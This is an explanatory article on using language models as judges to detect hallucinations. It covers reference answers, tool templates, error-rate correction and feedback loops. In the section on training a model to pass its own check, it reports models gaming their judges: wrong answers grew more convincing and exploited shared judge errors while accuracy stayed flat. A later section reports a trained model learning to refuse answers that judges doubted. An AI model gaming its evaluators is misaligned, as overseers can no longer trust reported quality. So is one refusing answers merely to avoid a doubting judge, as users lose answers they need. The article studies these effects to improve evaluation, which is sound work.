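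Another result suggests that judges usually accept a reference that corrects their mistake. For questions a judge had answered wrongly, the researchers used its answer as the false reference. The judge was about as accurate with this reference as with the true one, which contradicted its answer. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that references helped judges most on questions they couldn't answer.

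Prompting helped only partly. On SciQ, firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements, though it helped with plausible ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets without any special prompt.

Whether a judge should follow a false reference depends on the purpose of the check. If a test deliberately uses fictional answers, the judge needs to follow them. But a judge looking for false statements has good reason to reject the claim that Joyce John II is the best goalkeeper, even if it matches the reference, and real test sets do contain wrong references.

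### Why some judges seem lenient and others harsh

Several studies conclude that judges without references are too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often a reference typically changes a verdict.

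*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similarly generous scores. Twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on the news summaries, where the judge flagged four out of five correct sentences when it didn't have the article. The table compares the errors of several judges. Some of its figures are simple calculations from the published ones.

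| Task and judge | What the judge had for comparison | Wrong items passed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 7% | 80% |
| Short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 17% | 54% |
| Solar cells, Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11% | 31% |
| Solar cells, Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58% | 22% |

The differences come partly from the prompts. A judge told to rate a response from 1 to 10 doesn't have to find anything wrong. For the news summaries, the prompt listed kinds of errors to look for, and the researchers counted a complaint if it came up in any of three runs. Both choices make more flags likely. The choice of judge matters too, since the solar-cell judges differed greatly on the same task.

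The verdict also depends on what counts as an error. On the news summaries, a sentence was wrong if it didn't agree with the article. A judge that can't see the article has no evidence for most of the sentences. It will flag them if it treats missing evidence as an error, but it will pass most of them if it checks only whether they sound plausible.

A judge that can read the source can also be accurate about whether the source supports an answer but generous about whether the answer is correct. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) evaluated a chatbot that explains the rules for postponing university exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated the chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 could read the passages that the chatbot had retrieved. GPT-5.4's average score for whether the passages supported an answer was close to the people's (1.67 against 1.63),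 but its average for correctness was higher than theirs (1.44 against 1.24). An answer can be faithful to a passage that doesn't fully answer the question, so the passages alone may not be enough to judge correctness. The test was small, and GPT-5.4 agreed more closely with people about correctness when it graded answers from a higher-precision version of the same chatbot model.

References can also make judges too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct but passed only 3% of those they considered wrong. The correct answers it rejected often agreed with the official ones but were less specific. For example, a person might accept "the funicular opened in the 1910s" as true, while a judge with the reference "15 January 1918" might mark it wrong, even though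 the answer is incomplete rather than hallucinated.

Finally, the same judge can look lenient on one collection of answers and harsh on another. With the reference, Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of the correct solar-cell answers and accepted 10.3% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, it still overestimated the systems' accuracy, at 25.2% instead of 20.4%. If 80% of the answers had been correct and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have reported

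0.80 × 0.834 + 0.20 × 0.103 = 0.688,

or an accuracy of about 69%, and it would have looked too harsh.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With the retrieved material, Opus put the systems' accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right, although it had rejected a third of the correct answers. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with reference answers before using it without them. Such a test is informative only if it counts wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected separately, and uses the same kind of answers the judge will later see.

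## How should the judge be instructed, and what does its hallucination rate mean?

How often a judge misses errors or raises false alarms depends on its instructions as well as its knowledge. The obvious instruction is broad: report whether the output contains anything false or unsupported. A narrow instruction allows a flag only for a known falsehood or a contradiction of the user's message. It might read:

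> Flag the response only if it contains a claim that (a) contradicts a fact that you are sure of and any ordinary reference work would confirm, or (b) cannot be true if what the user stated is true. Quote the claim. For (a), name the fact. For (b), quote the user's words. If a claim is merely unfamiliar, very specific or unsupported, list it under "cannot tell". Ignore opinions, fiction that the user asked for, and explicit corrections of the user's mistakes.

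A careful judge would apply the two instructions to the bakery leaflet as follows.

| Claim in the leaflet | Broad instruction | Narrow instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen is Norway's capital | Flag | Flag: the capital is Oslo |
| The bakery opened in 2016 | Flag | Flag: the owner wrote 2019 |
| Open every day; closed on Sundays | Flag | No flag |
| The funicular opened in 1921 | Flag | Cannot tell, unless the judge knows the date |
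| The bakery won a bread prize in 2022 | Flag | Cannot tell |
| Nine full-time staff | No flag | No flag |

The judge catches all five faulty claims with the broad instruction and two with the narrow one. Under the narrow instruction, it passes the opening hours because they contradict each other but not the message. For it to flag such errors, the instruction would have to include self-contradiction as a third ground.

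Both judges flag the leaflet as a whole, since one bad claim is enough. After the owner corrects the capital and the opening year, the broad judge still flags the leaflet, but the narrow judge passes it with three errors left.

Under the broad instruction, a judge that takes "unsupported" literally also has to flag good leaflets for any true detail the owner didn't mention.

### What published templates ask for

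Opik, an evaluation tool from Comet, includes a ready-made judge prompt. According to *Hallucination*, a page of Opik's documentation, developers supply the input and the output, and can add a context, which is text the output should be faithful to. Under the prompt's rules, the output must not include information that contradicts the context or goes beyond it, and "should not contradict well-established facts or general knowledge". The judge must also ignore the input when assessing faithfulness.

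Under this last rule, the judge should disregard the owner's message if the developer passes it as the input, so the leaflet's wrong opening year gets through. If the developer passes the message as context, the judge should flag the year, but also every true remark about Bergen that the owner didn't make. Without context, the rule against new information can't be applied, and the judge can rely only on well-established facts.

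Comet's worked example, *Evaluating Opik's Hallucination Metric*, tests the metric without context on 50 ChatGPT replies to general requests. Its code counts how often the judge's "yes" or "no" matches the label, on both good and hallucinated replies, and the result is about 80%. The example concludes that the metric detects about 80% of the hallucinations, but the figure is accuracy, not recall.

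DeepEval, another testing tool, requires context and treats it as correct. As DeepEval's *Hallucination* explains, a judge decides for each document in the context whether the output contradicts it. The score is

documents that the output doesn't contradict / all documents

so an unsupported claim such as the bread prize costs nothing. Averaging over documents can also hide a real error. If the owner supplies the original message and a tram timetable, a leaflet with the wrong opening year contradicts one document out of two. It scores 0.5, which is just enough to pass at the default threshold. DeepEval recommends the metric only for context that somebody has selected and trusts. It advises against using it on live systems that retrieve their own context, because the retrieved passages may be irrelevant or wrong.

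Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* is mainly about live traffic. Langfuse, which makes software for recording what AI applications do, suggests running a judge on 5% to 10% of that traffic. The judge compares each output with the recorded input and context, and treats unsupported claims the same as false ones.

Langfuse also suggests a free first step, a short program that looks for numbers in the output that don't appear in the context. It would wrongly flag a leaflet that advertised "9 full-time staff", because the 9 is a calculated value. Langfuse expects such false alarms and uses the program only to choose which outputs the judge should read.

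The three tools attach the word "hallucination" to quite different measurements.

| Tool | Compares the output with | Does an unsupported claim count? | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opik | General knowledge, and any context | Yes, if there is context | Hallucination |
| DeepEval | The required context | No | Consistent with every document |
| Langfuse | The recorded input and context | Yes | Hallucination, in its sample code |

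### What to ask for besides a verdict

Langfuse advises against rating hallucination from 1 to 5, because readers can't tell what a 3 means. OpenAI's tutorial *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024) reports a similar problem. GPT-4o compared 270 deliberately invented answers with expert answers and rated each from 1 to 10. All should have received the lowest rating, but the judge gave some partial credit and averaged 95% of the ideal score. When it also had to give reasons, that average fell to 92%.

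OpenAI then replaced the scale with five described categories, such as one for answers that agree with the expert but add details. The test contained no correct answers, so it could not measure false positives, and a judge that gave every answer the lowest rating would have scored 100%.

Ratings are also hard to repeat. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, twelve judges rated each response ten times, with some randomness in their wording. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict can also change between runs, but small shifts in the judge's assessment are less likely to affect it.

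A judge that reads a whole answer in one pass can overlook a single invented detail. Langfuse therefore has the judge list the claims, check each one, and flag the answer if any claim fails. This raises the false positive rate for long answers. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of wholly correct answers with 20 claims. To flag only 1% of them, it would have to reject at most about one true claim in 2,000.

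A "cannot tell" verdict lets the judge label the bread prize accurately. It also makes the final report more useful, because a developer learns more from reading that 2% of claims are false and 30% are unsettled than from reading that 98% passed.

Asking for quotations lets a simple program confirm that the words appear in the output and, for an input contradiction, in the user's message. Naming the contradicted fact, such as "The capital is Oslo", gives the reviewer something to check in seconds, unlike a comment such as "this looks invented". The requirement should also discourage the judge from flagging the prize, for which it has no contrary fact to name. The judge can still make up a fact, though. It might reject the funicular's real opening year, 1918, and confidently name 1920.

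Refusals should be counted separately because they assert little or nothing. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and a wrong answer to 26%. The older o4-mini declined only 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer model's error rate was about a third of the older one's across all questions, but the difference was much smaller across the questions each model attempted, at 54% and 76%.

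A hallucination rate can also rise because a model abstains less often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only the incorrect answers would miss the increase in correct ones.

A judge can't check an opinion, so "the cosiest bakery in Bergen" should pass. "Voted the cosiest bakery in Bergen" is a factual claim, because the vote either took place or didn't. Fiction that the user asked for should pass too, unless it conflicts with the user's scenario.

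### From flags to an error rate

Suppose that 100 of a model's 2,000 outputs (5%) are wrong. With the broad instruction, the judge has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.20. With the narrow one, it has a recall of 0.15 and a false positive rate of 0.01. The table shows what these invented rates would produce.

| | Broad instruction | Narrow instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
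| Correct outputs flagged | 380 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| All flags | 440 | 34 |
| Share of outputs flagged | 22% | 1.7% |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 44% |

The broad judge's flagged share is more than four times the true rate of 5%, and the narrow judge's is about a third of it. A developer who took these shares for hallucination rates would get two very different impressions of the same model.

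Anyone who reviews the flagged outputs by hand must trade effort against coverage. With the broad instruction, they read about seven outputs for each error found and miss 40 errors, while with the narrow one they read just over two per error and miss 85. The extra reading may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for bakery leaflets.

If the judge's recall and false positive rate are known, the true rate follows from the flagged share. Let t be the true share of wrong outputs, r the recall, p the false positive rate and f the flagged share. The judge flags a share r of the wrong outputs and a share p of the correct ones, so

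f = t × r + (1 − t) × p.

Subtracting p from both sides gives f − p = t × (r − p), and therefore

t = (f − p) / (r − p).

For the broad instruction, this is (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. For the narrow one, it is (0.017 − 0.01) / (0.15 − 0.01) = 0.007 / 0.14, also 5%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It came from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

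The formula is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the developer assumes that the broad judge's false positive rate is 0.19 when it is 0.20, the result is 0.03 / 0.41, or about 7%. If the developer assumes 0.21, the result is under 3%, and anything above 0.22 makes it negative.

An error of the same size distorts the estimate even more with the narrow instruction. Assuming a false positive rate of 0 instead of 0.01 raises the estimated hallucination rate from 5% to 11%, and assuming 0.02 makes it negative. The estimate is calculated by dividing by the difference between the judge's recall and its false positive rate. For the narrow judge this difference is only 0.14, which magnifies any error about seven times.

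### Estimating the judge's error rates

To estimate the judge's recall and false positive rate, a developer can have people label a random sample of outputs and run the judge on the same sample. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 wrong outputs and 380 correct ones. Suppose the broad judge flags 12 of the 20 and 76 of the 380. The estimates are then 0.60 for recall and 0.20 for the false positive rate. Both match the true values, but the developer can't know that from this sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.39 to 0.78 for recall and from 0.16 to 0.24 for the false positive rate.

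Those margins make the correction almost useless here. If the false positive rate is 0.16, the formula gives a true rate of 14%, and if it is 0.24, the result is below zero. The labels alone show that 20 of the 400 outputs were wrong, which is 5%, with a margin from about 3% to 8%. The developer would do better to count the labels and ignore the judge.

Labelling only the flagged outputs takes less work, but it measures only the judge's precision. To estimate recall, someone also has to label outputs that the judge passed. In the example, the narrow judge passes 1,966 of the 2,000 outputs, and 85 of those are wrong.

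There are better ways to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts, such as prediction-powered inference. It measures the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the labelled sample, then subtracts that gap from the judge's rate on the remaining outputs. In the example, the judge flags 22% of the sample and people mark 5% as wrong, so the gap is 17 points. If the judge also flags 22% of the remaining outputs, the corrected rate is 5%.

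Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the true rate and the judge's recall and false positive rate together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. They also restrict the judge's two rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample, which can bias the result slightly but makes it less erratic.

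Their basic method reduced the mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and variation, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

A weak judge adds little information to the human labels, whatever method is used to combine them. In the invented example, the correlation between verdict and truth is 0.21 with the broad instruction and 0.24 with the narrow one. Even an unlimited number of such verdicts would reduce the margin of error from the 400 human labels by only 2% to 3%. Shen and colleagues also assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model, so a new version of the model needs new labels.

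### When the labels are doubtful

These corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but two careful people could label the bread prize differently. One might call it a hallucination because nothing supports it, while the other accepts it because nothing contradicts it. If both have to answer yes or no, their labels partly reflect how each of them handles doubt. A judge's measured accuracy then depends partly on whether it handles doubt the way the labelers did.

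*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "Maybe" option for cases where both "Yes" and "No" are defensible.

They then used five commercial models to judge whether online comments were toxic. Choosing a judge the usual way, by comparing each one with a single agreed label, led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen with their own approach. People probably disagree more about toxicity than about dates, so the figure may not apply to hallucinations. But unverifiable claims pose the same difficulty, and giving human raters a "cannot tell" option would help as much as giving the judge one.

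### Judges that are consistently wrong

Running a judge twice tests whether its verdicts are repeatable, but not whether they are correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on about 541,000 verdicts. Two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they nearly always repeated their verdicts, but they also had a severe position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. This bias can't arise when a judge checks a single output, because there is no second answer to compare. But a judge that had learned the wrong opening date for the funicular would repeat its wrong verdict just as consistently.

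Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with the labels made every judge look better than it was. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa lowered the scores by 33 to 41 percentage points. A judge's rank could change by up to 14 places from one test set to another, so a judge that does well on a public test may be a poor choice for a company's own traffic.

Comparing judges with each other can expose an unusual one without showing which is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score a model that coaches dental hygiene students. One of the two commercial judges flagged hallucinations that no other judge reported. No dental expert has graded the responses, so it is unclear whether that judge was oversensitive or detected real errors that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues use such comparisons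 only to narrow down the candidate judges before experts spend time on them.

### The rates that developers publish

OpenAI publishes hallucination results in its system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. Its 2025 chart for GPT-5 covered real ChatGPT traffic. Besides the error rates, OpenAI reported the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for the thinking version of GPT-5 and 7.7 for o3. This helps because a model can also make fewer errors by saying less.

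OpenAI's cards from August and September 2026 use harder material. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, the company tested three sets of prompts:

- prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

A language model with web access checked the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had over 60% fewer on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% fewer on the others.

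Because this grader could look facts up, its rates aren't comparable with those of a judge working from memory.

OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucinations using only conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user reported. For the second measure, the grader has a known wrong answer instead of the usual known right one. The hallucination section doesn't state whether the grader could search the web. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, lists a test under the same heading, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

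OpenAI warns in both the August and September cards that the results do not estimate how often its models hallucinate in ordinary use. The company chose the prompts because they were difficult, so the error rates should be well above those in normal traffic.

Choosing prompts by past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but never the same ones. On a set of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate. Choosing prompts because users flagged an older model's answers to them therefore puts that model at a disadvantage.

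Even a published hallucination rate may soon change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes changes to OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra over about a day. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was lower in both versions, but it was about a third of Sol's in the original and about a fifth in the revision.

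OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, objected that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. That number matters because it affects whether the change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance. If the rate is a share of responses, the change would mean about two fewer bad responses out of 100, which could easily be chance, but 110 fewer out of 5,000, which is too large a difference to be chance.

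### Comparing two versions of a model

Langfuse considers judges reliable enough to follow trends and to choose outputs for review, but not reliable enough to trust on every verdict. The correction formula shows why trends are easier. If the same judge checks two versions of a model, and its recall and false positive rate are the same for both, then

difference in flagged share = difference in true rate × (r − p).

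As long as r is greater than p, the version with more errors gets more flags, even if nobody knows either rate.

The measured difference between two versions will be smaller than the true one. If a new version halves the true error rate from 10% to 5%, the share of outputs flagged falls only from 24% to 22% under the broad instruction, and from 2.4% to 1.7% under the narrow one. A developer would need about 7,000 outputs from each version with the broad instruction, or 6,400 with the narrow one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. With correct human labels, about 430 from each version would be enough.

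The comparison fails if the judge's error rates differ between the versions. The judge's recall can fall as models improve, because they tend to stop making the errors that are easiest to catch. If the narrow judge's recall drops from 0.15 to 0.05 while the true error rate stays at 5%, the flagged share falls from 1.7% to 1.2%. This 29% drop is the same as in the example where the true error rate halved.

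The false positive rate can also change, for instance because the new version writes longer answers with more claims to check. If the broad judge's false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.22, it flags about 24% of outputs, the same as if the true error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%.

The judge may also change. DeepEval's default for one type of judge is "jev-latest", a name that presumably refers to a different model after each release. A developer should record the exact judge and its prompt, and judge the old model version's outputs again whenever either changes. Both versions of the model should also answer the same questions, because harder questions from users can look like a decline in the model.

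Comparing figures from separate reports is riskier still, because the prompts, the judge and the definition of an error may all differ. OpenAI warns in the Astra card's section on unsafe requests that its graders and datasets change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores directly with those in earlier cards.

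## What happens when a model is revised or trained on verdicts given without a reference?

If a judge wrongly flags the leaflet's "nine full-time staff" and the verdict is only logged, the measured hallucination rate will be slightly too high. If a program instead sends the verdict back to the model and asks it to fix the leaflet, the model will probably delete or change a correct number. The invented bread prize, which the judge missed, stays in the text, and the owner may trust it more because the leaflet was checked.

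Training on verdicts has a wider effect, because it changes the model as well as the text. Suppose a developer has a model write thousands of leaflets, then trains it to write more like the ones the judge passes. If leaflets with an invented prize pass as often as those without, the training doesn't discourage inventing prizes, but it encourages the practice if a prize makes a leaflet more likely to pass.

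### Revising on a judge's reports

Kumar and colleagues, who had varied what a judge could read, also had models revise their answers using the judge's reports. One test used IFEval, a set of instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as length, format or required words. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported the faults it found, and each model revised its own responses. A program then counted the constraints met, because a second judge might have shared the first one's mistakes.

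The researchers ran the same cycle on factual questions from HaluEval and arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with Llama as the only writer. The table shows the results after one revision.

| What the model received | Constraints met (IFEval) | Answers correct (HaluEval) | Solutions correct (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original output) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Reports from a judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
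| Reports from the same judge with that material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The exact failures, from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, false alarms in the judge's reports led the models to break constraints their responses had already met. When the models could revise without a report, they fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With reports from the judge that couldn't see the instruction, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as violated. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else.

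On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% in the first round, and repeating the cycle lowered it to 71% and then 68%. Passing on only the judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss by about 60%.

The drop to 70% overstates the danger for an ordinary chatbot, because this judge saw only the response, and a deployed judge usually sees the user's message too. The result is more relevant when some requirements are in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that the judge isn't shown. Kumar and colleagues imitated that case by removing the constraints from each request before showing it to the judge. With this judge's verdicts, the share of constraints met fell by 8 percentage points, whereas asking for a revision without a verdict raised it by 6 on the same responses. They added this test after their planned experiments, but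 two repeats gave almost the same loss.

The HaluEval test is closer to an ordinary check without a reference, because the judge saw the question and the answer and lacked only the background text. Accuracy fell by about 4 points after revision with Gemini's reports, but it also fell by 3 points after a bare request to revise, so the reports themselves may have done little harm. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When Haiku also had the background text, its reports raised accuracy by 16 points, far more than Gemini's did, so the benefit of informed feedback depends heavily on the judge.

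On arithmetic, the judge saw the worked solution without the problem. Its reports did less damage than simply asking for a revision, after which Llama turned 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check a constraint, but has nothing more to consult once it has solved a problem. This explanation is incomplete, because the model could have worked through the problem again. The checking program's feedback made no correct answers wrong on HaluEval or GSM8K, because the program requested a revision only when the answer was wrong.

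Even an exact list of failures left one IFEval constraint in ten unmet. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let 19 models revise their work on writing tasks up to eight times, with a complete and correct list of the remaining faults each time. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger model would therefore make better use of correct reports than Kumar and colleagues' models did. It might also act more thoroughly on false reports, but neither study tested this.

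### When a model reviews its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some experiments reported to show that a model can improve an answer by rereading it, without outside information, had relied on reference answers. These experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a correct answer could never change and accuracy could not fall.

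With that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions, so the total fall was 13 answers, but the other models' accuracy fell too. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues explain that asking a model to look for problems pushes it towards another option, and the wrong options in that test often look relevant.

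Whether a review helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a) × f − a × b.

The same review can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose it fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 2% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 10.8 percentage points, while one that starts at 95% loses 0.4.

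Zhang tested 29 open models. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some gains were large. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. But the same model scored 88% before revision on Kumar and colleagues' sample of GSM8K, so many of its answers marked wrong in Zhang's test were probably correct solutions that were cut short or written in a form the scoring program couldn't read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to fixing format problems like these.

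The evidence that self-correction can work is better for problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models for values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. A second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without breaking any correct answer, and raised DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Self-correction was much less selective on expert-level multiple-choice questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but turned another 9.3% from right to wrong.

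Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, argue that a model reviewing its answer is mostly just answering again, because the review brings in no new information. They gave both people and models two attempts at mathematical questions. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while four of the five models stayed level or declined slightly. People received no new information either, so the lack of it can't fully explain why most of the models didn't improve. A review can still use information that was overlooked in the first attempt, as in the logic problems.

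### Training a model to pass its own check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired answers that had passed with answers to the same question that had failed, then used direct preference optimisation to make the passing answers more probable.

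After two rounds, the model answered the 1,319 test questions. The judge passed 94% of its answers, up from 72% before training. The share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

A hidden audit revealed the difference. A program compared each final answer with the number in the answer key and counted only exact matches. The key was never used in prompts or training, so the model could not adapt to it. Without the audit, the judge's pass rate would have looked like a great improvement.

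The answers themselves had become more convincing. On a smaller sample, Zhou gave the original, untrained judge wrong answers from before and after training. It passed 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The later answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the cause was the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

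Requiring several judges to agree gave little protection. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B judge the answers, and accepted an answer only if all three passed it. The panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average across three runs, and 55% in the best run, because the training had favoured answers that exploited the judges' shared errors. Using the panel's verdicts as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy.

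The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the size of the gap depends on the error rate. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer in a short format without extended reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points, although the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, where the model was truthful 89% of the time, the judge's pass rate didn't become inflated. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the inflation appeared in three of five runs.

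Selecting answers can have the same effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one its own judge rated highest. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

To fix this, Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then passed 1.2% of the wrong answers, down from 72% when it was only told to recalculate. A judge that works independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the number it passes can't exceed the number of questions it would get wrong itself. When these independent answers decided the reward, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed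 flat.

This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, committing to an answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. Krumdick and colleagues' judges made a similar error when they compared answers with their own incorrect ones. The method also needs answers that a program can match.

### Rewarding agreement

Some training methods skip the judge and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, if that answer is wrong, training makes it more common and so more likely to be rewarded in the next round. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) avoided this feedback by taking all the majority answers from the model as it was before training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except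 one specialised in mathematics had problems during long training that rewarded agreement among its own answers or its confidence.

Newer results are more favourable. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's agreement with itself improved the model as much as rewarding it from an answer key, and avoided faults that a judge passed on. For example, when judges doubted a kind of answer, the trained model learned to refuse to give it, and using several judges didn't prevent this. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled under what conditions training without labels works.

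### Self-checking that reduced hallucination

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check a fact before answering and to abstain if the check failed. Their method, VeriFY, has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a second question that approaches the same fact differently.
3. It answers the second question.
4. It answers the original question again, with the second question and its answer in view.
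5. It compares its two answers to the original question, and abstains if they are inconsistent.

For example, a model might first date the funicular to 1921, then state that it was already running in 1919, and finally give 1918. It would then abstain because its dates conflict.

On TriviaQA, the share of questions that the small model Gemma 2 2B answered wrongly fell from 40.8% to 19.6%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from 58.5% to 55.5%. It abstained on the rest. Altinisik and colleagues report that hallucination fell by 9.7% to 53.3% across all their models. The improvement carried over only partly to harder questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, about 60% of the answers Gemma 2 2B still gave were wrong.

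The finished model uses no reference answers, but it was trained with them. The researchers had the model produce examples of the five steps for questions with known answers, while a larger model wrote the second questions and made the comparisons. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the check found agreement, or if the first answer was wrong and the check found a conflict. They excluded wrong answers from what the model learned to imitate, so that it could learn from a failed check without learning the falsehood.

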